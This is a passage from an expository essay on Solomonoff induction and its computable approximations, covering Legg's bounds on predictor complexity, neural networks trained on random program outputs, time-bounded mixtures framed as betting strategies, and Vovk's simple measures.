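Sterkenburg's sharpest criticism is that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of universal machine and limits. For example, we can build a machine that makes the rule "always give probability 1/2" count as one. If a program begins with a 1, the machine outputs random symbols. If the program begins with a 0, the machine skips the next thousand bits and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. It is universal because it can run any program with about a thousand extra bits added. But an approximation limited to programs shorter than a thousand bits contains only the probability-1/2 rule.

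So describing machine learning as progress towards Solomonoff's ideal tells us very little, because the description would fit whatever methods the field had produced. Sterkenburg applies this point to work by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on neural networks with randomly chosen parameters. They found that such networks favour functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly, and they suggested a link with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting evidence about one particular bias, but thinks the link adds nothing to it. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), which relates the ideal to the type of network behind current language models, raises the same question of whether the link adds anything. Such a comparison becomes informative once we fix a machine and measure how far the network is from the ideal for that machine.

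Universality gives no reason to prefer one universal machine to another, because all of them have it equally. We could still exclude contrived machines like the one above and base the approximation on a simple, ordinary programming language, which is much less arbitrary. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a most natural machine. But they would be arguments that some patterns deserve more weight than others, and Sterkenburg thinks we should then discuss that bias openly and drop the appeal to a universal ideal.

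### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind did fix a machine in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs, ran them, and trained neural networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time. Running random programs on a universal machine samples from M, and predicting with a distribution's own conditional probabilities gives the lowest expected log loss on samples from it. A network that minimized its loss on enough samples would therefore predict as M does, without searching through programs when it makes a prediction.

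The programs were written in a variant of a minimal programming language with seven instructions and an output alphabet of 17 symbols. Each ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. The team trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences in 500,000 batches of 128. It then tested them on 6,000 sequences of the training length and on sequences four times as long.

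Larger networks predicted the program outputs better, and longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks had a lower loss than an upper bound that the team calculated for Solomonoff's predictor. This result is weaker than it seems, because the predictor's real loss may be far below the bound. The bound adds log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each instruction in a shortened version of the program that produced the data, so it is 56 bits for a program shortened to 20 instructions. It leaves out every other program with the same output, and the predictor benefits from those too. The team calls the bound loose, though it notes that the bound uses the generating program, which the networks never see. The data were also mostly easy to predict, since only about one random program in 5,000 produced an output without a regular pattern.

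A second test used data for which the optimal predictor is known. The sources choose each symbol with probabilities that depend on a limited number of preceding symbols, and an efficient algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over these sources. Trained on this data, the largest Transformers matched the algorithm, and the largest LSTMs (networks that read one symbol at a time and update a memory) came close. This is good evidence that networks can learn to behave like a mixture, although this mixture covers a far narrower class than M does.

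Networks trained only on program outputs also did somewhat better than chance on 15 other tasks, such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers. The small gain in accuracy came from the Transformers. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers' predictions quickly got worse after position 256, the length of the training sequences, and their errors were often ten times those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best at this length. This is a serious weakness in a predictor whose main appeal is its long-run performance.

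The paper's convergence result assumes that the number of samples and all the limits on the programs grow without bound, that the network can represent the target distribution, and that training finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic and say that, given them, the conclusion follows tautologically. They do not claim that their networks are universal, and no trained network could be, because it is a computable predictor and so has its own diagonal sequence.

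They also prove that the random programs need not come from fair coin tosses. A different distribution over programs still gives a universal mixture under mild conditions, chiefly that every possible beginning of a program has positive probability. They used this freedom to raise the share of interesting outputs from 0.02% to 2.5%, but had not yet retrained the networks on the new data when the paper appeared. They hope eventually to favour programs relevant to human tasks. That would probably make the networks more useful, and it is also the kind of choice about bias that Sterkenburg wants researchers to defend on its merits.

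Li and Teng follow up this work with a guarantee that covers a change of machine. Suppose a network learns from the mixture for one universal machine, and we then test it on sources drawn according to the weights of another. Let c be the largest difference between the complexities that the two machines assign to any source. Let η be the network's expected regret against the mixture on which it was trained, with data drawn from that mixture. Then, up to constant factors in the last term,

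average error of the network ≤ average error of the second machine's mixture + (c + 4ᶜ·η).

The bound does not grow with the length of the data. It gives defenders a partial answer to Neth, since approximations built on different machines can both do well on average, although they disagree forever on some individual sources. The factor 4ᶜ also means that the network must be very accurate. A source can be up to 4ᶜ times as likely under the second machine's weights as under the first's, which magnifies any errors the network makes on it. Even if c is only 10 bits, 4ᶜ is about a million, so η must be around a millionth to keep that term near 1. Li and Teng assume that training reaches the required accuracy. This would be difficult to check, because η depends on the ideal mixture's probabilities, which no program can compute.

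## How complex must a powerful predictor be?

Every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequences, but one might still learn all the simple ones. Legg asked how long a program must be to do this, and whether a short, elegant program could do most of what Solomonoff's predictor does.

Wide coverage matters because the strongest guarantees in Bayesian learning require the true source of the data to be among the learner's hypotheses. When the source is unknown, a wider set of hypotheses is more likely to include it. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) reviews such guarantees and warns that Bayesian learning can fail badly when the true source is missing. It compares the learner to Sherlock Holmes, who can safely eliminate suspects because one of the people in the story must be guilty.

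Here, the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. As before, a predictor learns a sequence if its predictions are all correct from some point on. It may use unlimited time and memory but must always halt. The results hold up to additive constants.

### Simple predictors can learn complex sequences

Predicting a computable sequence never takes a predictor much longer than the shortest program that prints the sequence, since the predictor can run that program. Often a far shorter predictor is enough. For example, if a sequence is a million random bits followed by only 0s, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no errors after the first million bits, even if no program much shorter than a million bits can print the sequence.

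In that example, all the complexity lies at the beginning, but Legg shows that a short program can also learn a sequence that stays complex however much of its beginning we cut off. If a block of 1,000 random bits repeats forever, for example, the rest of the sequence always takes nearly 1,000 bits to describe. A short program that looks for repeating patterns will still learn it, because the program can copy the block from the data. Other short predictors learn every primitive recursive sequence, meaning one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

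So a predictor needs to contain only the information that it cannot get from the data. Legg measures this information by the length of the shortest predictor that learns a given sequence. This length is at most the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity plus a constant, and it can be much smaller.

### Storing one number

A predictor could try to learn every sequence of complexity at most n by running all programs of up to n bits and comparing their outputs with the data. But it may wait forever for a program that never prints another symbol. Legg solves this by storing in the predictor the number h of these programs that print forever.

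After k symbols of data, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols. This step always finishes because h of the programs print forever. The predictor then finds the first program, in a fixed order, whose output agrees with the data, and predicts the next symbol of that output. If none agrees, it predicts a fixed symbol.

Suppose there are only five programs. A prints 0s forever, B prints 0101… forever, C prints 1s forever but very slowly, D prints 0110 and stops, and E prints nothing. Then h is 3. If the data are all 1s, the predictor starts badly, because A, B and D finish before C and none of them fits. But D never prints a fifth symbol, so from that symbol on the predictor has to wait for C, and its guesses are right.

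The same is true for any n. Only finitely many programs stop printing, so beyond the longest of their outputs, the h programs that finish are exactly the ones that print forever. The data eventually rule out every one of these programs that prints a wrong sequence.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, so h takes n + 1 bits to write down. Marking where the number ends takes about 2 log₂(n + 1) more. The predictor's complexity is therefore at most

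n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + constant,

which for n = 1000 is about 1,021 bits plus the constant. The saving is enormous. A table recording whether each program prints forever would need one bit per program, or about 2¹⁰⁰¹ bits. The count can replace the table because the predictor finds out which programs keep printing by running them.

### Why a much shorter predictor cannot work

The lower bound follows from the diagonal argument. A predictor's diagonal sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, where c is a constant. The predictor does not learn this sequence, so if it learns every sequence of complexity at most n, the diagonal sequence must have complexity above n. The predictor's complexity is therefore greater than n − c.

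For n = 1000, the shortest suitable predictor is thus between 1,000 and 1,021 bits long, ignoring the constants. Legg notes that the argument also works for measures of complexity that count time or memory, since reversing one bit adds almost no time or memory.

Legg concludes that very powerful computable predictors are necessarily complex. However, 1,021 bits is only about as much as 128 characters of plain text, and a one-megabyte program is long enough, in principle, to learn every sequence of complexity up to nearly 8 million bits. The hard part is obtaining the right bits, because no program can compute h from n. If one could, a predictor containing it would need to store only n, which takes about 10 bits for n = 1000, and for large n the predictor would be far shorter than the lower bound allows.

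### Single sequences that need a long predictor

The lower bound applies to a predictor that must learn a whole class of sequences, but some individual sequences also require a long predictor. Legg shows that for every n, there is a sequence of complexity about n + 2 log₂ n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn.

The proof combines all the predictors shorter than n bits into one, which stores how many of them there are. At each step, the combined predictor runs every program shorter than n bits on all strings up to the length of the data, until that many programs have halted on every string. It then copies the guess of whichever of these programs has made the fewest errors so far. Once the data are long enough, these programs are exactly the genuine predictors.

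The combined predictor guesses wrong at every step of its diagonal sequence. It copies the short predictor with the fewest errors so far, so that leader is also wrong at every step. Suppose there are ten short predictors and one of them makes only five errors in total. The leader then never has more than five errors before its next one, so each predictor can err at most six times while leading. That accounts for at most 60 steps, but the sequence is infinite. The same argument rules out any finite number of errors, so every short predictor must make infinitely many.

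The combined predictor has a complexity of about n + 2 log₂ n, most of which comes from the stored count. Its diagonal sequence is hardly more complex. For n = 1000, the diagonal sequence is roughly as complex as 1,000 random bits followed by 0s. A trivial predictor learns that second sequence, but a short predictor lacks information it needs to learn the diagonal sequence, and no amount of data can make up for this.

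### The difficulty comes from slow sequences

These two sequences differ in how long they take to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, of any length, prints the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n.

After n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps those that have printed at least n + 1 symbols and agree with the data, then predicts the next symbol printed by the first of them in a fixed order. The correct program eventually joins this group and stays there. After that, only the finitely many programs before it in the order can cause errors, and each can cause at most one, because the predictor drops a program once its output differs from the data. The predictor therefore makes only finitely many errors.

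The predictor does not need to store h, because it stops waiting for a program at the time limit. It needs the same few lines of code whether the data come from a 30-bit program or a million-bit one, but it takes very long to run. With 50 symbols of data, it runs about 2⁵¹ programs for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total to make one guess. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 160,000 years.

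Legg adds that we could replace 2ⁿ with a faster-growing computable limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and the predictor would grow only by the length of the new limit's description. If no predictor shorter than 1,000 bits can learn a sequence, the time needed to compute that sequence must therefore repeatedly exceed every limit that we can describe in much less than 1,000 bits. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute.

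Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds, another Latvian computer scientist, had proved a two-way version of this result decades earlier. As Zeugmann and Zilles present it, a predictor that always halts can learn every function in a class if and only if a single computable time limit covers them all, with finitely many exceptions allowed for each function. We already know that such a predictor exists exactly when a computable list includes the whole class. Given the list, let t(n) be the longest time that any of the first n functions takes to produce its nth value. Each function on the list stays within t once n passes its position. Conversely, given a time limit, a program can make the list by cutting off any computation that runs too long. In *On the Interplay Between Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann (2020) restates the equivalence as one of a family of results that characterize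 learnable classes by the computing time of their members.

The stored number h is in effect a compressed time limit, because it fixes how long the predictor waits. There are only finitely many sequences of complexity at most n, so some computable time limit covers them all. But describing any such limit takes about n bits, since a shorter description would give a predictor simpler than the lower bound allows.

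Every predictor that learns all these sequences must also be extremely slow. Once a predictor has learned a sequence, we can regenerate the sequence by feeding the predictor its own guesses. If the predictor were fast, all the sequences it learned would be fast to compute too, and a much shorter predictor could learn them.

### What no formal system can prove

Legg's last theorem is about proving that a predictor works. It applies to any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check) that can express the statement "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity at most n". For every n above some threshold, the system cannot prove this statement for any predictor, although it is true of infinitely many.

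The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A program goes through all the proofs in the system until it finds a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity at most n. It then prints that predictor and halts. The program needs to contain only the axioms, the proof checker and the number n.

Suppose the axioms and proof checker take 5,000 bits and n is 10,000. Writing down n takes about 22 bits, so a program of about 5,022 bits can search the system's proofs for a predictor that provably learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If the search found one, the program would be a description of that predictor in about 5,022 bits. But any such predictor must itself have a complexity of nearly 10,000 bits. The search therefore never succeeds, so the system contains no proof that a particular predictor learns all these sequences.

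This argument assumes that everything the system proves is true, but consistency, a weaker assumption, is enough if the system includes ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can prove the lower bound, so if it could prove that p learns all these sequences, it could also prove that the text of p has complexity near n. Chaitin showed that a consistent system cannot prove that any particular text has complexity above a fixed level.

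Legg infers that we cannot find these predictors mathematically, though it is more exact to say that we cannot identify them. For n = 1000, we can write down 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs, one for each possible value of h, and be certain that one of them works, but if 1,000 is above the threshold, we can never prove which. Combining all the candidates into one predictor does not help, because the combination would be a short program and could not learn the whole class. In practice, the candidates that store too large a value of h would wait forever.

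Legg also argues that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and extends this to reinforcement learning agents because they have to predict their future rewards. This claim goes further than the theorem, which concerns only classes that include extremely slow sequences. Proofs about time-limited classes remain possible, such as Legg's own proof about the 2ⁿ-step predictor. Experiments could not supply the missing proofs, since a predictor that has been right a billion times may still make infinitely many errors later.

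### How high is the threshold?

Legg puts the threshold "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, but gives no calculation. In the proof, the threshold is roughly the length of the axioms and proof checker, plus the constant from the lower bound, plus a few bits for n. For the threshold to be about 1,000 bits, the axioms and proof checker must fit in about 125 characters. They might take only a few bits on a machine with a built-in instruction for checking proofs in set theory, or millions on an awkward machine.

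A closely related threshold applies to formal systems, which cannot prove that any particular object's complexity exceeds a certain level. Baez (2016) calls this level surprisingly low in *Surprises in Logic*.

Estimates of this kind also depend on the programmer's ingenuity. On a similar question, researchers have competed to build the smallest Turing machine whose behaviour cannot be settled by ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. According to *Logical independence*, a page maintained by the online research collaboration bbchallenge, the smallest known machine had 7,910 states in early May 2016 and 230 in October 2026. Written out as tables of instructions, these machines take roughly 240,000 and 4,600 bits, so the best known size fell by a factor of about 50 while the axioms stayed the same.

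These sizes are only a rough guide to Legg's threshold, but they make a threshold of several thousand bits seem more plausible than one of 1,000. Several thousand bits is still less than a page of text, so Legg is right that the theorem applies at sizes people might care about.

### Does the physical world contain such sequences?

In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard replies that the slow sequences behind these results cannot occur in nature. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history, and 2ⁿ exceeds that number beyond n = 400. Any sequence generated by a physical process therefore meets the 2ⁿ-step limit, and Hibbard considers it reasonable to accept the short predictor as an elegant universal predictor for the physical world.

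But the predictor could not run in that world, because making one guess after 400 symbols would take about 2⁸⁰² steps, far more than the universe can perform. Hibbard acknowledges this and leaves open whether any predictor efficient enough to run in our universe can learn every sequence that our universe can generate.

Physical limits also weaken the guarantee. A universe limited to 10¹²⁰ operations can print at most 10¹²⁰ symbols, and a guarantee that the predictor will be right from some point on is useless if that point comes after the last symbol. The short predictor can make one error for each program that comes before the correct one. If the correct program is 400 bits long, more than 10¹²⁰ programs can come before it, so the guarantee allows an error on every symbol the universe ever produces. For a 30-bit program, it allows about two billion errors.

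Hibbard also considers a game in which the source reacts to the predictor. The source, called an *evader*, chooses each symbol after seeing the predictor's earlier guesses and tries to make the next guess wrong. For any computable time limit, Hibbard proves that some predictor eventually predicts every evader that stays within the limit, and that some evader eventually evades every predictor that stays within it. Each wins by simulating all the opponents it might face, which takes far longer than the limit allows. A player that tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds against any opponent, but one that uses a pseudo-random program loses to an opponent with enough extra computing power.

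Hibbard tested much weaker players, which learned their opponent's behaviour using lookup tables that grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player ended up with all the resources and kept them, although more frequent random moves could prevent this. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes the game as an arms race in computing resources. Hibbard later based a measure of intelligence on the game. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) describes this measure as using a hierarchy of increasingly difficult sets of evaders. An agent's score is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader.

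### Fewer errors, and limits on both sides

Part of the short predictor's weakness comes from following a single program. Bārzdiņš and Freivalds found a much better rule for any computable list of binary sequences, and Zeugmann and Zilles identify it as the halving algorithm of modern machine learning. The predictor takes a block of sequences from the list and guesses the next bit by majority vote among those that still fit the data. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining sequences. If none is left, the predictor moves on to a much larger block. It makes at most about 4 log₂ N errors on the sequence at position N. At position two billion, that is about 124 errors, while following the first sequence that fits could lead to two billion.

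Legg and colleagues report a similar gap for random sources. They measure the error at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √q)² over the possible symbols, where p is a symbol's predicted probability and q its true probability. If the true source has weight w, the total expected error of a mixture is at most ln(1/w). For a learner that always follows the hypothesis with the highest current weight, the bound is 21/w. With w = 2⁻³⁰, the bound is about 20.8 for the mixture and 22.5 billion for the other learner. The larger bound is sharp in some constructed examples, but the actual error is much smaller in many important cases. When following the top hypothesis performs poorly, picking one at random according to the current weights often does better.

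Voting and mixing reduce the number of errors but not the computing time, since the predictor still has to run all the programs. Legg considers several ways to change the problem. Giving the predictor an oracle would make it even less realistic. Limiting only the predictor's resources would leave every impossibility result in place, because the limited predictors are a subset of those the results already cover. Limiting only the source's time makes learning in the limit trivial, since the short predictor succeeds. Limiting only the source's memory also makes it trivial, because a deterministic machine with fixed memory must eventually return to an earlier state, after which its output repeats.

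Legg therefore suggests that the only reasonable approach may be to limit both the source and the predictor, and to ask both whether the predictor ever learns and how quickly. He expects this to be much harder to analyse.

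## What can a mixture with a fixed time limit learn?

The simplest way to limit both the source and the predictor is to set one time limit t(n) in advance, such as n² steps for data of length n. The hypotheses that run within this limit form a *time-bounded class*, and a program can compute a mixture that dominates all of them. The mixture needs somewhat more time than t(n), so it never belongs to that class.

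### Building the mixture

A hypothesis μ is in the class if some program computes μ(x) exactly within t(n) steps for every string x of length n. No program can tell in general which programs always keep to such a limit, but the mixture can be built without this information by listing all programs and stopping each run after t(n) steps. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) uses a construction of this kind. *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems* (Nandakumar, S and Tiwari, 2026) credits that construction to earlier work by Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn.

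Program k on the list gets weight 2⁻ᵏ. Until the data reach length 2ᵏ, its share of the mixture gives probability 1/2 to each possible next symbol. After that, the share follows the program's predictions. If the program ever takes more than t(n) steps, or its probabilities for x0 and x1 don't add up to its probability for x, the share goes back to 1/2 permanently. Every share is therefore a proper hypothesis, even if its program fails either test.

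Because the programs join gradually, each prediction uses only a few of them. Nine programs have joined after 1,000 symbols, and 19 after a million.

Suppose program k does keep to the limit. As in any mixture, its weight costs k bits of regret. Its late start costs at most 1 more bit for each symbol it missed, since its share lost exactly 1 bit on each of those. So on any data, of any length,

regret against program k ≤ k + 2ᵏ bits.

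This is the same kind of guarantee that Solomonoff's predictor has, with k + 2ᵏ in place of the Kolmogorov complexity, and it has the same consequences when a hypothesis in the class generates the data.

The constants are very large, though. The bound for program 20 is already more than a million bits. If programs are listed by length, over a billion shorter ones come before any 30-bit program, so a 30-bit program would join the mixture only after more than 2^1,000,000,000 symbols.

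Leshem uses a less extreme schedule, in which program e joins after e(e + 1)/2 symbols with weight 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)). Leshem applies it to primitive recursive predictors, but the method works for any class of predictors that a program can list and run, including time-bounded ones. Under log loss, program 1,000's low weight would add about 20 bits to the mixture's loss, and its late start would add at most 500,500. But the mixture has to run about 1,400 programs after a million symbols, instead of 19.

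### Predictions as bets

Complexity theorists usually state results like this in terms of betting. A bettor starts with one dollar and divides all of it between the two possible next symbols. The money on the correct symbol doubles, and the bettor loses the rest. A predictor that assigns probability 0.7 to a 1 corresponds to a bettor who puts 70% of the money on 1 and 30% on 0. If the next symbol is a 1, the bettor's money grows by a factor of 1.4.

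After a string x of length n, the bettor's capital is d(x) = 2ⁿμ(x), where μ is the predictor's measure. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ d(x) = n − (total log loss in bits),

so each bit of loss that a predictor avoids doubles the bettor's money. The correspondence also works in reverse, since the share of the money on each symbol gives a probability for that symbol. The function d is a *martingale*, which means that d(x) is always the average of d(x0) and d(x1).

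Starting with $1, a bettor who follows Laplace's rule of succession has 37 cents after ten alternating symbols, while one who knows the pattern has $1,024. A mixture is like dividing the dollar among several bettors and never moving money between them. If 50 cents goes to the bettor who knows the pattern and 50 cents to one who treats each symbol as a fair coin flip, they have $512.50 in total after ten symbols. One bettor dominates another if it always has at least a fixed fraction of the other's money.

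Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues prove their theorem for a more general game in which the house can take a cut. The bettor's money d satisfies d(x0) + d(x1) = 2ˢ·d(x), and such a function is called an *s-gale*. With s = 1 the game is fair. With s = 1/2, a bettor who divides the money evenly keeps about 71 cents of each dollar per round. When s is below 1, a bettor can make unlimited money only if the matching predictor's total loss over n bits falls below sn bits by wider and wider margins. The polynomial-time dimension of a sequence is the lowest s at which polynomial-time bettors can still do this, and it measures how unpredictable the sequence is to them.

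### Counting the steps

Nandakumar and colleagues show that for any polynomial t(n), a betting strategy that runs in time

t(n) · n · log n

can dominate every strategy that a program computes exactly in time t(n). The logarithm is the number of programs that have joined. For each of them, the strategy has to check that the program kept to the limit on every beginning of the data, which takes up to n runs of t(n) steps. With t(n) = n² and 1,000 symbols, each program in the class may use a million steps, and the mixture needs about 10 billion. (This leaves out the cost of simulating one machine on another, which adds at most about another logarithmic factor.)

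Most of the extra work comes from starting over on each string. A predictor that keeps its records from one symbol to the next has already checked the earlier data, so it needs only about log n new runs per symbol, or about 10 million steps in this example.

Slower schedules reduce the overhead further. If program k joins after 2 to the power 2ᵏ symbols, only three programs have joined by symbol 1,000 and four by symbol one million. The number of programs can grow as slowly as we like, though programs then join even later. But it must keep growing, or the mixture would include only finitely many programs. So no constant multiple of t(n) is enough for this construction.

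### No predictor covers its own class

No construction can avoid the overhead altogether. For any predictor that needs t(n) steps to give its probabilities after n symbols, a rival can run that predictor and predict the symbol it gives the lower probability. This takes only t(n) steps plus a little time to compare the two probabilities. On the predictor's diagonal sequence, the rival is always right, so the predictor's regret after n symbols is at least n bits.

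This rival may be just outside the predictor's own class if the class has a limit of exactly t(n) steps. If the class allows any constant multiple of t(n), the rival is inside it, so the predictor fails to dominate its own class, and proving this requires no unproved assumption.

How long the diagonal sequence takes to compute also depends on what we count. Legg argues that for infinite sequences we should count the time needed to generate or predict the next symbol. By that measure, the diagonal sequence takes barely longer than the predictor's own answers. But producing the first n symbols from scratch takes n runs of the predictor. For t(n) = n² and n = 1,000, that is about 333 million steps, compared with a million for a single answer. For t(n) = 2ⁿ, the earlier runs together take no longer than the last one, so producing all n symbols takes at most about twice as long as a single answer.

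In betting terms, the bettor never gets ahead on the diagonal sequence. *Resource Bounded Measure* (2011) presents a general form of this fact, the Measure Conservation Theorem. Suppose a bettor reaches a dollar on every sequence that begins with 010. Fair coin tosses produce such a sequence with probability 1/8, so the bettor must start with at least 12.5 cents. The theorem gives the same minimum for a bettor with limited resources, even if it only has to reach a dollar on the sequences beginning with 010 that comparable resources can produce. Such a bettor therefore cannot start with less than a dollar and reach a dollar on every sequence that comparable resources can produce.

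The same pattern holds for much larger classes. Leshem proves that no primitive recursive predictor can match every other primitive recursive predictor on every sequence, although a computable predictor can. Filan and colleagues note that the speed priors, like Solomonoff's predictor, cannot belong to the computability class whose sequences they predict. For the same reason, a mixture that covers every polynomial time limit must take more than polynomial time.

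### One source that defeats every predictor in a class

The diagonal construction needs a different source for each predictor. Another argument uses a single source against a whole class, but it depends on an unproved assumption. Consider predictors that take at most c·2ⁿ steps on symbol n, where c can be any constant. Let g(n) be the number of times that 2 divides n, so g(7) = 0, g(8) = 3 and g(48) = 4. Suppose that a program can compute the nth symbol of the source in g(n)·2ⁿ steps, and that with any less time the symbol is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. (Symbols at odd positions then cost next to nothing.)

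A predictor with c = 3 can compute every symbol except those at multiples of 16, where it has to guess. A predictor with c = 4 can also compute the symbols at positions 16, 48, 80 and so on, so it has to guess only at multiples of 32. Among the first 1,000 symbols, the second predictor can compute 31 that the first can't. It therefore gives the data about two billion times as much probability, and this ratio keeps growing. A predictor with c = 5 outperforms the one with c = 4 in the same way. All of these predictors run in time proportional to 2ⁿ, so no member of the class can dominate the rest.

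The assumption is strong, because a symbol must change from completely unpredictable to certain when the available time rises from just below g(n)·2ⁿ to g(n)·2ⁿ. We could weaken it by letting the required times grow faster, for example as 100 to the power g(n), so that each level takes 100 times as long as the one before. But the factor has to stay constant, or the better predictor would fall outside the class.

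Neither argument rules out a predictor that dominates a class whose time limit grows strictly more slowly than the predictor's. The mixture with slow joining is such a predictor when it sees each symbol before predicting the next.

### When the source needs more time than the limit

The regret bound holds on all data, so a mixture with a fixed time limit still predicts about as well as the best hypothesis in its class, even when the true source is too slow to belong to that class. How well that hypothesis predicts depends on where the source needs the extra time.

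Suppose a program exceeds the limit only once, at symbol 5,000. The mixture stops using it, although the program would have predicted every later symbol correctly. But the list also contains a version of the program with its own timer, which predicts 1/2 when time runs out and then continues. This version stays within the limit if the limit leaves a little time for running the timer. It is longer, so it has a smaller weight, but it loses only 1 bit at symbol 5,000.

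The loss is also moderate when some symbols take longer to compute than others. A mixture that covers the predictors with c = 3 eventually learns to compute most symbols of the source above and loses about 1 bit in every 16 symbols, because it has to guess at the multiples of 16. However, a small excess in the source's running time does not guarantee a small loss. The mixture can be wrong about every symbol of a diagonal sequence, even though each symbol may take only slightly longer to compute than the limit allows.

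The mixture can also do better than every member of its class. Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive recursive predictor is wrong about half the time in the long run. If these predictors are listed in a suitable order, a weighted combination of them makes only on the order of √N log N expected errors in N symbols. The regret bound allows this because it only limits how much worse the combination can be than its members.

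A different problem arises when the predictor has to work out the past symbols for itself. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) considers a predictor that knows the source's program and must give a probability for each output, but learns each output only by computing it. If the outputs take a long time to compute, the predictor falls further and further behind the source.

Garrabrant's example uses bits f(n) that take 2ⁿ steps to compute. With less time, no method predicts them better than always assigning probability 1/3 to a 1. The sequence to be predicted has f(n) at each even position n. At position 2k + 1, it has a 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) is 1, and a 0 otherwise. A predictor with only n² steps for position n should assign a 1 the probability 1/3 at even positions and 4/9 at odd ones.

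For k = 3, the output at position 7 combines f(7) and f(1000), and the output at position 1,000 is f(1000) alone. At position 7 the predictor has 49 steps, too few to compute f(7), which takes 128. At position 1,000 it has a million steps, more than enough to compute f(7) but far too few to compute f(1000). From f(7) it can determine whether the two outputs are equal, but not what either of them is.

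The algorithm, which resembles Solomonoff's, samples random programs and favours those whose guesses agree with the outputs computed so far. One kind of program guesses 1 at position 7 with probability 4/9. At position 1,000 it repeats that guess if f(7) = 0 and reverses it if f(7) = 1, so it is either right both times or wrong both times. A program that makes a fresh guess at position 1,000, guessing 1 with the correct probability of 1/3, will often contradict its earlier guess and be wrong at least once. The algorithm therefore keeps the first kind far more often. At positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the probability it assigns to 1 switches between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settles on 1/3.

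This failure is more troubling than the earlier ones, because the correct rule is simple, runs well within the time limit and is among the programs the algorithm samples. The delay causes the failure. If the predictor had seen the output at position 7 before reaching position 1,000, it could have combined that output with f(7) to get f(1000) exactly.

*Bounded Solomonoff Induction: Three Difficulty Settings* separates such problems by the length of the delay. The predictor may use A(n)² steps, where A is a very fast-growing function, and is compared with rivals that use about A(n). In the easiest setting, the source needs at most A(n + 1) steps for its nth output. The predictor can compute all the earlier outputs but not the current one, and an algorithm solves this case almost completely. In the next setting, the source can take any finite time. This provably rules out one of the most valuable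 properties a predictor can have in the easiest setting. In the hardest setting, the source may never produce some of its outputs, and only those it does produce count.

### Vovk's simple measures

The mixtures above add programs very slowly. After a million symbols, the first one runs only 19 programs, none longer than about four bits. In *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, Vovk (1989) studied how to estimate the probability of the next bit when the mechanism generating the sequence is sufficiently simple. According to Filan and colleagues, Vovk limits both the description length and the running time of each hypothesis, and lets both limits grow with the data.

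A measure ν is *(α, γ)-simple* if it has an infinite binary description from which a universal machine can compute ν(x), for any x of length n, in at most γ(n) steps while reading only the first α(n) bits. Vovk proved that if α is logarithmic, γ is polynomial, and both are computable in polynomial time, then a single polynomial-time predictor can predict sequences drawn from every (α, γ)-simple measure.

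For example, a source could be a coin whose chance of landing on 1 is an arbitrary real number, rounded at step n to its first log₂ n binary digits. By step 1,000 the source has used about ten digits. The digits may follow no pattern, so the class includes sources that no finite program describes completely, which the earlier lists of programs leave out.

A direct construction shows why the description has to be logarithmic in length. The mixture gives equal weight to every way of filling in the first α(n) bits and limits the running time of each resulting program, as before. With α(n) = 2 log₂ n, there are about n² possible beginnings. If the time limit γ(n) is also n², a predictor that keeps its records needs on the order of n⁴ steps per symbol, or about a trillion at n = 1,000. This is slow but polynomial. If α(n) were √n, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ beginnings at n = 10,000, and their number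 would grow faster than any polynomial in n.

The true description's first α(n) bits have weight 2^−α(n), so the regret is at most α(n) bits. With α(n) = 2 log₂ n, that is about 20 bits after 1,000 symbols and 40 after a million. Unlike the earlier bound, this one grows with the data, but slowly enough that the average regret per symbol tends to zero. It is also the same for every hypothesis in the class, regardless of a program's position on a list.

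Including even a short program still takes a lot of computation. A 30-bit program that has to read all its bits before its first prediction is in the class only if α is at least 30 from the start. Adding 30 to α multiplies the number of beginnings, and the running time, by about a billion. Alternatively, the program could join when 2 log₂ n reaches 30, after 32,768 symbols, which is still far fewer than 2 to the power of a billion.

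We have to choose both limits before the data arrive. Filan and colleagues note that for many polynomials larger than γ, the predictor fails on some measures that become simple under the larger limit. For example, if the predictor takes n⁴ steps per symbol, a short program can produce the first n symbols of its diagonal sequence in about n⁵/5 steps, so a limit slightly above n⁵ would include that sequence.

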